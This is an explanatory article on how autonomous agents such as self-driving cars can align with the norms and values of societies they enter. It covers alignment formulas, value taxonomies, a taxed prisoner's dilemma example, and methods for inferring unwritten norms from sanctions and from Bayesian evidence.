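# Value Alignment of Agents Entering Open Societies

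## Entering agents, host societies and how they can mismatch

Value alignment of agents entering open societies is the artificial intelligence problem of how an autonomous machine or program with one set of values can fit into a society that runs on another. Suppose engineers tune a self-driving car in one city and its owner sends it to work in a second. In the first city, whoever reaches a junction first goes first. In the second, drivers on the busier road keep going, and those on the side road edge out until somebody gives way. No sign or law mentions this habit. The car stops at the line and waits for its turn while the queue behind it grows.

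The car is an entering agent, or newcomer, which is an autonomous agent that joins a society it was not designed for and whose norms it did not help to make. The host society is everyone, human or artificial, already interacting under those norms when the newcomer arrives. A trading program that joins an online market is also an entering agent. Much of the theory comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of interacting agents in which rules and expectations help to steer behaviour.

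### Norms, values and groundings

A norm is a rule or shared expectation about what members of a society must, may or must not do. Some norms are prescriptive, meaning that an authority lays them down. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, ed. Villata, 2018) give the example of traffic law, which a legislature issues and an executive body enforces. Other norms are conventions, which grow out of what members repeatedly do. The same survey describes a workplace where a usual amount of labour emerges, and colleagues then criticise or shut out anyone who works too hard or too little. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) calls the two routes top-down and bottom-up. The difference affects what a newcomer can learn in advance. A car's builder can read the second city's traffic code before the car sets off, but nobody has written down who edges out first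 at the junction, a convention that people enforce by honking.

A value is a general standard, such as safety or equality, for judging one state of the world better than another. Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, borrow the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition, in which values are beliefs tied to feelings that point to desirable goals, apply across situations and are ranked by importance. A car can hold a value without having feelings, in the sense that its software scores outcomes by that standard. Noriega and Plaza's working assumption is only that values determine preferences between states of the world.

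A value system is the set of values that an agent or a society holds, ranked by importance. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes norms, which define what a society permits, from value systems, which determine what an agent prefers. The two interact because breaking a norm can bring a gain as well as a penalty, and the agent needs some way to weigh them.

A label such as "equality" can't be used to rank anything until someone decides how to measure it. A value's grounding is its concrete, measurable meaning in a given context, and the same value often has competing groundings. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that income inequality alone can be measured with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas, which may rank the same two countries differently.

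Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, put these words into mathematics. Their basic object is a trajectory, a sequence of situations and the agent's actions in them, such as one car's passage through a junction. For each value, an alignment function A gives every trajectory a number, which is higher when the trajectory serves the value better. These functions together express the grounding. An agent's value system is then a set of weights w, each above zero and all adding up to one, and the agent prefers whichever trajectory has the higher total:

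w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₘAₘ

Two agents can disagree about the functions or about the weights, and a remedy for one disagreement may do nothing for the other.

### Closed and open societies

In a closed society, the designer fixes the membership or builds the members, and so can fit norms and agents to each other. An open society lets agents built by other people join and leave, and it cannot inspect how they decide. Noriega and Plaza describe four settings for studying value alignment, which differ considerably in how much the designer controls.

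Setting 1 is a hybrid online social coordination system, a closed online environment where people and artificial agents interact. Examples include Uber, Airbnb and a system that coordinates a city's traffic. Every action is a message that passes through the system's interface, so the interface controls who enters and what each participant can do at any moment. Participants make their own decisions, by methods the system cannot see. This is a fairly small problem for the designer, because the interface can block a forbidden message whatever the motive behind it.

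The designer of such a system can also settle its values beforehand. Noriega and Plaza describe a cycle in which the owner, the builder and the users agree on labels such as safety, decide what observable ends each label stands for, choose indicators (such as accident counts or residents' satisfaction), build in norms and incentives that promote those ends, and check the results. In their traffic example, the city wants a system that is safe, sustainable, cheap and popular, residents want safe and fluid traffic, and car manufacturers want a system that is easy to comply with and favours self-driving vehicles over ordinary ones. If the parties cannot agree on the labels and their order, the project may end there. But they can argue over these choices before the system starts running, whereas the builder of an entering agent took no part in that discussion.

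Setting 3 is a policy sandbox, a simulation that models the streets, the rules and the drivers. A city can use it to test special privileges for self-driving cars before granting them.

Outside such systems, the burden of alignment shifts to the agent. In Setting 2 the agent's own values drive its behaviour, though it may also have to acknowledge the values of its surroundings. Noriega and Plaza want designers to distinguish when the agent's behaviour serves its own needs and preferences from when it is well adapted to the context. The car at the junction, for example, may meet its own standards but not the junction's. With no interface to rely on, its designer has to decide what the car can perceive, whether a perception enters its decision-making as a belief or as a fact, and what kinds of action its decisions trigger. The decision model, which the builder can inspect but the host society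 usually cannot, might be anything from hardwired responses to deliberation about plans.

Setting 4 puts the agent "in the wild", where its actions have real effects and it may meet other artificial agents that nobody vetted. Noriega and Plaza's approach is risk analysis backed by legal liability. Before release, the people responsible break each risk into hazard, impact and likelihood and try to reduce all three. They might give a personal travel assistant a credit limit, for example. After an accident, they assess the damage, assign responsibility and compensate the victims. If the assistant books a tourist apartment that a booking site lists but that does not exist, someone has to determine whether misuse or malfunction caused the loss, and whether the owner, the manufacturer or the site is at fault. The owner is responsible if they delegated the task. If the agent acted on nobody's instructions,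 Noriega and Plaza concede that liability may be extremely difficult to establish. Some prevention is still possible in the wild, mostly by restricting what the agent may do, but much of the effort goes into repairing harm after it occurs.

Real streets fall somewhere in between. Pennsylvania controls entry. PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has tested cars in Philadelphia since July 2025 but is still not allowed to run them there without a safety driver. The state can see much less of what the cars do after entry. When a mother photographed a Waymo at a junction with seemingly nobody at the wheel, the state transport department directed the company to investigate itself, whereas a host that worked through an interface could have checked its own records. Waymo reviewed about two dozen of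 its cars' trips near the junction and reported a driver in every one.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch occurs when an agent doesn't know a local norm. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens differ slightly from city to city and that solid and flashing lights mean different things in different places. A car that learned one city's signals can misread another's, even when its builders and the city agree that the ambulance should get through. More information fixes this kind of mismatch. Before Waymo began autonomous driving in London with specialists behind the wheel, it had local professionals drive tens of thousands of miles there and used that driving to train its software in a simulated London. In unusual situations, the car can also ask a remote operator, for example, whether a person waving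 it through a red light has the authority to do so.

Entering agents may keep meeting norms they don't know, though. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company spreads to 15 US cities and counting, its vehicles keep meeting situations for which they have no script. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) studies systems whose norms change with circumstances, as a country's do between peace and war, and examines whether a new agent will eventually recognise the norms however it behaves, or only if it chooses its actions cleverly. In a system where neither is guaranteed, an agent may not learn the norms however long it stays.

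A car and a city may also share a value but interpret or measure it differently. Noriega and Plaza expect nearly every stakeholder in a traffic system to list safety as a value, but most to mean something different by it. Safety could be measured by accidents or by traffic violations, for example. If a car's builder counts violations, the car might keep to the limit on a ring road where everyone else drives a little above it, so that other traffic has to swerve round it. The car would have a perfect record by the builder's measure, but residents who count collisions would consider it a hazard. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give a starker example in which two people both appeal to the good of the community, but one defends a polluting factory because it provides jobs and the other opposes it because of the pollution.

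Information can resolve only some disagreements about groundings. If the builder chose violations as a proxy for collisions, evidence that violations no longer track collisions is reason enough to change the measure. But if the builder really does mean violations, the newcomer can learn what the host means by safety and still disagree. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming near-consensus within a society on what values mean, with medicine as their real-world example, and letting only the weights vary. That assumption seems reasonable for long-standing members but is least safe for an agent from elsewhere.

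A newcomer and its hosts can also hold the same values but rank them differently. The self-driving car in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* weighs safety, comfort, efficiency and legality. Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's lane beside a solid centre line, and only legality and efficiency are at stake. With invented numbers, waiting behind the van scores 1 for legality and 0.2 for efficiency, while crossing the line scores 0 and 1. A newcomer that puts 0.7 of its weight on legality and 0.3 on efficiency gets a total of 0.76 for waiting and 0.30 for crossing, so it waits. Local drivers with the weights reversed get 0.44 and 0.70, so they cross. They all know the law and agree on what counts as legal and efficient. Learning the local weights would explain to the newcomer why drivers behind it hoot, but would not by itself give it a reason to adopt those weights.

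Watching an agent does not even reveal its exact weights. In this example, any agent that puts more than four-ninths of its weight on legality waits, so agents with mild and strong preferences for the law behave the same way. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) makes the general point that different relative preferences can produce the same behaviour.

Lastly, the newcomer may hold a value that the host lacks. Suppose the builder comes from a city where people value quiet streets, and the car's software penalises use of the horn. In the new city, drivers sound the horn at every blind bend and nobody treats noise as good or bad. The weighted sum above cannot represent this case, since it starts from one shared list of values and gives every value on it some weight. Observation can establish that people in the new city place no value on quiet, but whether to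 keep the penalty is for whoever set the car's values to decide. The host may also hold a value that the newcomer lacks. Koopman reports that residents of Shoreditch, in London, complained about Waymo cars that repeatedly reversed down a narrow street during overnight tests; Panigrahi attributed the reversing to data collection and said that the cars now avoid the area. One reading is that the residents valued undisturbed nights and whoever planned the test routes gave them no weight.

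An agent and its host society can know each other's values fully and still rank them differently, or hold values the other lacks. Human newcomers can face the same problem. Osman observes that fire departments have well-defined values, that these commonly differ from one place to another, and that new firefighter students usually arrive with value systems of their own. Osman proposes training over values in agent-based simulations, which are computer models of many interacting individuals, and this could bring recruits closer to their department's value system. Under this proposal, the recruit adjusts to the department, which may not be the right approach when the newcomer is a machine or the host's norms are bad.

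### The order of the work

How much an agent can adjust depends on its design. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* distinguishes norm-unaware agents, which outside agencies may have to force to comply, from norm-aware agents, which decide whether to comply based on their goals, the penalties and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help create and revise norms, because they can reason about which values a norm supports.

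For an agent with that last ability, the work roughly starts with measuring how well the host's norms serve the newcomer's values. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) offers a formula for this that compares one norm with another. The newcomer has to learn unfamiliar norms by watching, and it can try to infer the values behind them. It then has to detect conflicts and choose whether to comply. The parties can settle some conflicts through explanation and argument, or by combining their value systems into one. Meanwhile, the host decides whom to admit, whether to make breaches impossible or punish them afterwards, and which norms to change. The newcomers may alter the society whatever the host decides. Self-driving cars face all of this on public roads. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses their move between driving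 cultures, which are the informal patterns of driving in a place beyond what its traffic law requires. A builder who can manage that move still has to decide which local habits the car should copy.

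## Measuring how well a society's norms fit a newcomer's values

A builder who has a foreign city's traffic code still has to work out which rules would serve the car's values and which would work against them. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) calculate how well a norm fits a value. They compare the world before and after each action that happens under the norm, score how much better or worse the world has become by the standard of that value, and average the scores.

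### The alignment formula

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a labelled transition system, which is a set of states and the actions that cause transitions from one state to another. A state might record how much money each person holds.

The model represents a value as a preference between states. For an agent α and a value v, the function Prf(s, s′) gives a number from −1 to 1 for how much α prefers state s′ to state s with respect to v. A positive number means α prefers s′, a negative number means α prefers s, and zero means α is indifferent. The number should depend only on properties relevant to the value. If the value is equality between men and women, equal pay and equal parental leave count, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 does not. Sierra and colleagues give no general method for turning such properties into a number, so anyone who applies the model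 has to supply the function, which amounts to choosing a grounding.

A norm changes the transitions between states of the world. Payday takes a worker's money from x to x + salary in a country without income tax, but only to x + 0.8 × salary in a country with a 20% tax, so the same work leads to a different state. Sierra and colleagues call the states and transitions that exist under a norm its normative world.

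To score the norm, they follow paths through its normative world. A path is a chain of transitions, each of which starts where the last one ended. Most worlds have far too many paths to list, so they draw x paths at random, cut each to l steps, and compute

Algn(n, v, α) = [ sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every sampled path ] / (x · l)

where n is the norm, and s and s′ are the states before and after a step. A positive result means that life under the norm tends to move towards states that α prefers. Subtracting one norm's score from another's gives their relative alignment, which shows which of the two suits the value better and by how much.

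The α in the formula matters most to a newcomer because it identifies the agent whose preferences are used to compute alignment. How well a norm aligns with equality, for example, depends on which agent's preferences are used. A host society might average its members' preferences and get a collective score of 0.3 for one of its norms, while a newcomer gets −0.3 for the same norm, and the two scores can both be correct.

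### A taxed prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues try the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 6 each. If both defect, they get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, but two defectors are worse off than two cooperators. The state of the world is the two players' running totals. The players can stand for a newcomer and a resident of the host society.

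The norms are taxes. Under the first there is no tax. Under an incremental tax, players pay nothing on a gain of 0 or 3, pay 3 on a gain of 6 and pay 5 on a gain of 9. Under a fixed tax they pay one third of every gain. After tax, the newcomer and the resident take home the following:

| Round | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the newcomer defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
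| Only the resident defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Sierra and colleagues write four preference functions for the value of equality. A strict egalitarian measures the gap between the two players' totals as a fraction of the larger total, and scores a round by how much that fraction shrinks. A purely selfish agent ignores the gap and scores its own gain as a fraction of its new total. The other two functions fall between these extremes. One multiplies the selfish score by how close the totals end up, and the other takes half the difference between the two players' proportional gains.

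One round shows how far these agents can disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that both players hold 9, the newcomer defects and the resident cooperates. Without tax, the totals become 18 and 9. The gap rises from 0 to 9/18, so the egalitarian's score is −0.50. Under the incremental tax, the totals are 13 and 9, and the score is −4/13, or −0.31. Under the one-third tax, they are 15 and 9, and the score is −6/15, or −0.40. The selfish agent's scores in the same three cases are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.40.

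| Agent's measure | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | −0.50 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| Own gain, scaled by closeness of totals | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Half the difference in proportional gains | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Purely selfish | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The egalitarian and the selfish agent rank the three norms in opposite orders, so the tax that best suits an egalitarian society is the worst of the three for a selfish newcomer. Sierra and colleagues describe the agent in the third row as wanting personal gain only if equality doesn't fall, but that agent's formula gives a positive score to a round that greatly reduces equality.

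The result also depends heavily on what the players hold beforehand, which Sierra and colleagues do not state for their own runs. Suppose the newcomer starts with 3 and the resident with 12, and they make the same moves. Now the newcomer's windfall closes a gap. The egalitarian agent scores no tax at 0.75, the incremental tax at 0.33 and the one-third tax at 0.50, while the selfish agent scores them at 0.75, 0.57 and 0.67. Because the newcomer starts out poorer, two agents whose values seemed completely opposed now both rank no tax first and the incremental tax last.

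For the full experiment, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of 10 rounds in each setting, so each score averages 200,000 rounds. The players chose at random from the actions open to them. In most settings, one player could only cooperate or only defect, while the other could do either.

In all four of those arrangements, the strict egalitarian ranked the incremental tax first, with no tax and the one-third tax tied behind it. The tie makes sense if the players started with very little. A one-third tax shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion, so it barely changes the relative gap between them unless they already had untaxed money. (They can't have started with exactly nothing, at least without some extra rule, because the formula would then divide by zero.)

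The two intermediate agents were mostly indifferent, favouring the incremental tax only when the resident always defected and so earned more than they did. The selfish agent's ranking depended on its earnings. When it always cooperated, it earned 0 or 6 per round and ranked no tax first, the one-third tax second and the incremental tax last. When its partner always defected, it earned 0 or 3 per round, amounts the incremental tax does not reduce, so it ranked that tax equal to no tax and put the one-third tax last. Sierra and colleagues also report a three-way tie for a selfish agent whose partner always cooperates, which is harder to explain, since that agent keeps the most money when untaxed. When both players chose their moves at random, they earned the same on average and no agent preferred any norm. The published results give only these rankings, so a reader can't tell by how much the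 top norm led.

### Grounding a value in checkable properties

All of these disagreements came from the choice of preference function, which somebody has to write. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes organising that work with a taxonomy. A broad label such as fairness sits at the top, with narrower labels below it and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. A label can have more than one parent (equal treatment belongs under both social justice and equality), but nothing can sit below a property.

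Their example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who asked for help and never offered any. A community that supported older people rejected this definition, since the older people mostly asked for help and weren't expected to volunteer. This community understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The corresponding property requires the difference between the actual spread of tasks and a perfectly even one to stay below a threshold. An agent that learned fairness from the single mothers would turn away the older people whom the second community exists to help.

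A community may also have to correct its own grounding. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a version of the app that compares a member's requests with the number of times the member was chosen to help. Some people volunteer repeatedly but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from making requests. The remedy is to add a property that counts offers to help instead.

Each node in the taxonomy also has an importance, which in Osman and d'Inverno's example runs from −1, for something the holder opposes, to 1. A parent's importance is the average of its children's. Setting a property's importance to zero removes it from consideration in a particular context. To measure alignment, they multiply each property's importance by the degree to which some behaviour satisfies it, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. In their example, a community satisfies balanced give and take to degree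 0.5 and even sharing of work to degree 0.9. These properties have importances of 1 and 0.5, so the alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2 = 0.475.

One party's behaviour can be assessed using another party's taxonomy. A builder can score the host's behaviour by the newcomer's taxonomy, and the host can score the newcomer's behaviour by the host's taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno also let one party hold a taxonomy that represents its beliefs about another party's values, although a newcomer would need some way to learn that taxonomy.

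Raw scores from two communities are not directly comparable, because the highest possible score depends on the importances each community assigns. Osman and d'Inverno give these importances elsewhere for the two uHelp communities. In a later version of their taxonomy, the single mothers put 0.8 on give and take and 0.7 on even sharing, while the group supporting older people puts 0.9 on even sharing and 0 on the rest. The same behaviour, which satisfies give and take to degree 0.5 and even sharing to degree 0.9, would score 0.515 with the single mothers and 0.81 with the other group. But perfect behaviour would score only 0.75 with the single mothers and 0.9 with the other group, so part of the difference comes from the scale. A builder comparing two possible host societies should look at how close each score comes to its maximum.

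Turning a value into a formula can also introduce mistakes. As printed, Osman and d'Inverno's property for balanced give and take requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, which favours members who ask for more than they offer, the opposite of what their text describes. A person reading the paper will notice and invert the fraction, but an agent given only the formula would enforce it as printed.

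### Likelihood, obedience and change

Sierra and colleagues treat every transition as equally likely, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. On a road it could be seriously misleading. Suppose that under some local habit of giving way, a car's arrival at a junction leads either to a smooth crossing, which a safety-minded agent scores at 0.1, or to a collision, which it scores at −1. With equal weights the habit scores −0.45. If a collision happens once in 10,000 arrivals, the properly weighted score is about 0.10, and a habit that looked dangerous turns out to be fine. (The numbers are invented, but any rare and serious outcome will have the same effect.)

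Weighting paths by their probability solves this in principle, but the probabilities depend on how people behave under the norm. In the taxed game, players choose at random, which hides the tax's effect on incentives. The incremental tax, which the egalitarian likes best, removes the whole reward for mutual cooperation by leaving two cooperators with 3 each, the same as two defectors. Defecting still earns more in any single round under all three norms. If both players responded by always defecting, they would earn equal amounts whatever the tax, and an egalitarian watching two players who started level would score every norm at zero. The experiment's ranking therefore applies to players who don't react to incentives, even though Sierra and colleagues define norms as working through incentives. The problem is worse for a newcomer, because residents may behave differently once it arrives.

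The calculation also assumes that everyone obeys the regulations, because in the model the world changes only through compliant actions. Everybody therefore pays the tax, which is reasonable for an online platform that deducts it automatically. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, call such perfect enforcement regimentation and note that it can be treated as the extreme case of a norm whose breaches the authorities always detect. Enforcement of speed limits usually falls far short of this. If every driver obeyed a speed limit, its alignment with safety could be very different from its alignment under drivers' actual behaviour, which is what a newcomer will encounter.

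The formula averages changes in how well a preference is met, so a norm that keeps conditions constant scores 0 whether they are good or bad. *Measuring Value Alignment* applies a version of it to a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe at every step, so it scores 0. A norm of driving fast when safe can take the car from safe to unsafe, a drop of 0.2, and then to an accident, a further drop of 0.4. Averaged over four possible paths, it scores about −0.22. The formula correctly ranks the slow norm higher, but a norm that kept the car permanently in the unsafe state would also score 0. The formula is therefore better suited to comparing norms from the same starting point than to judging a norm by its score alone. Osman and d'Inverno's measure avoids this problem because it is based on how far a property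 holds, not on how much it has changed.

For the strict egalitarian, averaging the changes also leaves only the first and last gaps in a game's score, because each round's score is the old gap minus the new one and the intermediate gaps cancel. Ten rounds in which one player is destitute until the final round score the same as ten rounds of near-equality with the same starting and final gaps. Sierra and colleagues mention that some agents may prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, and suggest taking the variance into account or giving more weight to the distant future, but they leave both for later work.

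A score can go out of date even if it was computed well. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, study systems of people and software whose norms may or may not fit their members' values. They expect any fit to be temporary, because members join and leave and both values and norms change, and they consider detecting a misfit systematically an unsolved problem. The formula has also had little testing on real societies. Sierra and colleagues tested it on their game, and *Measuring Value Alignment* contains no empirical test, though it suggests trying the method on survey data about Europeans' values.

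### Putting several values on one scale

Most newcomers have more than one value. Sierra and colleagues allow an agent to combine its scores for values such as security and privacy into a single preference, and they accept that judging values by outcomes ultimately commits them to values that people can compare. They leave the method of combining scores open. The simplest is an average, under which a norm that scores 0.6 for security and −0.6 for privacy scores zero overall, the same as a norm that affects neither. Someone who thinks no amount of security makes up for surveillance would find that result absurd.

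One technical advantage of a plain average is that it gives the same result whether a group combines scores across its members first or across its values first. With other methods, the order may matter. Suppose one member scores a norm at 1 for security and −1 for privacy, and another scores it the other way round. If the group takes each person's worst score and then averages those, the norm gets −1. If it averages the scores for each value across members and then takes the worst, the norm gets 0. When a newcomer is told that the host society is neutral about a norm, its members may be indifferent or bitterly divided.

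Montes and Sierra define value compatibility as the lowest alignment that a set of norms achieves with any of several values. A newcomer could use it to find the value that would suffer most, which an average might conceal. But it still needs a common scale, because identifying privacy as the worst-served value means comparing its score with security's. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) keeps the values as separate objectives and optimises them together, whether or not they are compatible. Methods of this type generally look for options that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. The user does not have to decide at the start how much security to give up for more privacy, but these methods tend to leave several options, and choosing among them requires that decision.

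### Outcomes and duties

The measures described so far score a norm by its results. Montes and Sierra explicitly defend this approach. They hold that a norm supports a value to the extent that it brings about the goal that grounds the value in a particular context. In a household, for example, the goal that grounds equality could be an even split of the chores. They determine how far a norm achieves such a goal by looking at outcomes.

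*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) takes the connection between norms and values as an input. Each norm has a rate for each value, from −1 if it totally demotes the value to 1 if it totally promotes it. The paper gives the example of wearing dark clothes at a funeral, a convention that promotes respect, but doesn't derive this from any effect the clothes have. The idea is clearer in an earlier definition, from *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), which says that a norm supports a value if its purpose is to achieve a goal in line with that value, so a norm can support a value whatever it actually achieves.

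Once the rates are known, a norm's score is the sum of each rate multiplied by the weight of its value. Serramia and colleagues describe border control at an airport, where one candidate norm lets all passengers cross freely and another obliges them to register their passports. Free crossing has a rate of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and registration has the reverse. If a society gives free movement a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5 (again, invented numbers), free crossing scores 0.5 and registration −0.5. For a newcomer with the opposite weights, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5. The host and newcomer share the same rates, so they disagree about the norms only because they rank the values differently.

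That shared starting point is the weakness of the approach for an agent from elsewhere. If the newcomer doubts that registering passports makes anyone safer, it needs a different rate, and Serramia and colleagues offer no procedure for finding one. Sierra and colleagues also object that the earlier work assumes the degree of support and has no formal model for assessing it. A host that believes in its border forms will keep rating them at 1 for safety even if they have never stopped a dangerous traveller, whereas a score based on outcomes would fall to zero as that evidence came in.

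However, a newcomer can often learn a norm's purpose much faster than its effects. Anyone at a funeral can explain why mourners wear dark clothes, but predicting a norm's outcomes requires a model of the society, which an outsider is unlikely to have on its first day. If a norm exists mainly to express something, its stated purpose may also be most of what there is to know about it. Serramia and colleagues add that dressing conventions differ between cultures, so an agent from a place where mourners wear white would value the respect but not the dark colour. An outcome-based model can give the same result, but only if its states include how the mourners feel.

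Montes and Sierra call the approach of Serramia and colleagues implicitly deontological, meaning that it is based on duty rather than consequences. The label is slightly loose, because judging a norm by its aim is different from holding that an act is right or wrong in itself. The stricter view poses a more basic problem for the alignment formula, because the preference function compares two states without including the action between them. A lie and an honest answer that lead to the same state therefore get the same score. Osman and d'Inverno allow actions as well as outcomes to have properties, and give a ban on lying as an example. One could change the original model in a similar way by making "somebody has lied" part of the state.

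The patch works if the newcomer's values treat lying as bad but not forbidden. If the newcomer's value is never to lie, averaging fails, because a lie lowers the score by at most 1 on one step, and small gains on many other steps can outweigh that. A builder who means "never" has to reject any norm that requires lying and then average over the rest. The same agent can therefore combine purposes, outcomes and absolute limits. But conventions like the one about funeral clothes are seldom written down, so the newcomer has to discover them before it can score them.

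## Learning the host's norms by watching

A newcomer can't count on learning an unwritten norm by asking a resident. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) give several reasons in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*: the two may share no vocabulary, the norm may have changed recently, or the resident may lie. Reading the traffic code, even with a language model, reveals only the written rules. But the newcomer can still watch what residents do, what they avoid and what makes them shout at each other. Inferring norms from such evidence is called norm identification.

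### Working back from a sanction

A sanction is a penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a breach. A newcomer who sees one can tell that somebody has done something wrong, but not what it was. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) have the newcomer look for events that recur just before sanctions. The newcomer needs a log of who did what and when, and it must recognise a yell or a shaken head as disapproval. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that it can, but acknowledge that recognising sanctions is a difficult problem in its own right.

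In one example, visitors to a virtual park move about, eat and drop litter. Suppose visitor A eats, drops a wrapper and walks on, and B then yells at A. An observing agent stores A's last three actions as an episode (eat, litter, move). Once it has collected enough episodes, it looks for patterns, starting with single actions. It calculates the share of episodes that contain each action and keeps the actions whose share reaches a threshold. It then combines these into pairs, tests the pairs in the same way, and goes on to triples. The pairs include repetitions, because a society might tolerate one dropped wrapper but not two.

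In a worked example, eating and littering each occur in all ten episodes, and moving occurs in four. The sequence "eat, litter" occurs in all ten and "litter, eat" in five. With a threshold of 50%, the observer has four candidates for a prohibition: eating, littering and the two sequences. Raising the threshold to 100% removes only "litter, eat".

Eating is harmless in this park, but it stays on the algorithm's list of suspected violations because the algorithm examines only episodes that end in a sanction, and visitors eat before they have anything to drop. No threshold can remove it. An observer that also counted visitors who ate, used the bin and heard no complaint would soon rule out eating as a violation.

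Savarimuthu and colleagues have the observer ask a nearby agent about one candidate norm at a time. A question such as "Is there a norm against littering?" is easier to answer than a request for all the norms of the park, and the observer already has some evidence to check the reply against. For future work, they suggest that the observer could also litter and see whether another agent yells at it, which doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. In a park the newcomer risks a scolding, but a car that learned about red lights this way could cause a crash.

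In their first experiment, 50 agents never littered, 46 did, and 4 punished litterers. One observer with its threshold set to 100% ended up with the same three candidate norms as in the worked example, so it still had to ask other agents. In a sample run where agents could ask only the four punishers, they had not all identified the norm until time step 91. When they could ask any agent that already held the norm, they needed 7 steps. Most of the speedup comes from agents learning the norm secondhand, and a mistaken norm could presumably spread just as fast.

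Another experiment had 50 agents in four societies. Two punishers of littering and two punishers of eating moved between the societies. By about step 463, one society had no punishers left, and by step 560 neither norm remained there. Some agents who knew the norms had moved away, and others had dropped the norms after checking again and finding no sanctions. Whether eating in the park broke a norm therefore depended on whether somebody who disliked it was present. The method identifies what gets punished, and the punishment may reflect one resident's private dislike.

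When the punishers did not move, memory helped agents identify the norm. On average, 77% did so in a society whose members remembered the norms of places they had left, compared with 47% in one whose members did not.

Dropping a norm when the sanctions stop can also be a mistake, because sanctions stop when everybody obeys. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect an agent that wrongly drops a norm to relearn it after a sanction. Alechina and colleagues use speeding fines to show that sanctions work only if the enforcer can observe the breach. A driver who speeds where there is no camera therefore gives the newcomer no evidence of the norm. Even when punishment is certain, it may come too late for the newcomer to learn from it. If a speeding ticket arrives two days after the drive, the newcomer has probably discarded its record of the drive.

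Obligations require a different search from prohibitions because the offence is a failure to act. For example, a waiter who yells at a departing customer may be angry that the customer didn't tip. Savarimuthu and colleagues recommend looking for obligations before prohibitions. Otherwise, the observer might conclude that the offence was paying the bill and leaving, which the customer did just before the waiter yelled.

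### Treating obedience as evidence

Sanctions are rare in a society where nearly everyone complies, but the compliance itself is informative. Cranefield and colleagues use both. For each candidate norm, the newcomer works out how probable an observation would be if the norm were in force and how probable it would be if there were no norms. It then updates its odds by Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, given the norm) / P(observation, given no norms)

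In an example with invented numbers, a newcomer to a park starts with a belief of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, that there is a norm against walking on the grass. Visitors would cross the grass half the time without the norm and 10% of the time with it. The newcomer sees five visitors in a row walk around the grass. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 0.590, with the norm and 0.5⁵, or 0.031, without it. The ratio is 18.9, so the odds rise to 2.1 to 1 and the belief to about 0.68.

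A sixth visitor then cuts across the grass and somebody yells. Suppose a yell follows a crossing with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't. The probability of both a crossing and a yell is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 with the norm and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 without it. The odds that the norm exists therefore rise tenfold, to about 21 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95.

| Observation | Probability with the norm | Probability without it | Belief afterwards |
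|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.10 |
| Five visitors walk round | 0.590 | 0.031 | 0.68 |
| Then one crosses and somebody yells | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| Or instead, one crosses and nobody reacts | 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.17 |

The last row shows the newcomer's belief after an unpunished breach. One crossing that nobody yells at cancels most of what the newcomer learned from watching five people walk round. How far the belief should fall depends on how often residents punish breaches. If they yell at only one crossing in fifty, the newcomer should expect silence with or without the norm, and the belief falls only to about 0.29. A newcomer that overestimates how often residents punish breaches will stop believing in norms that do exist.

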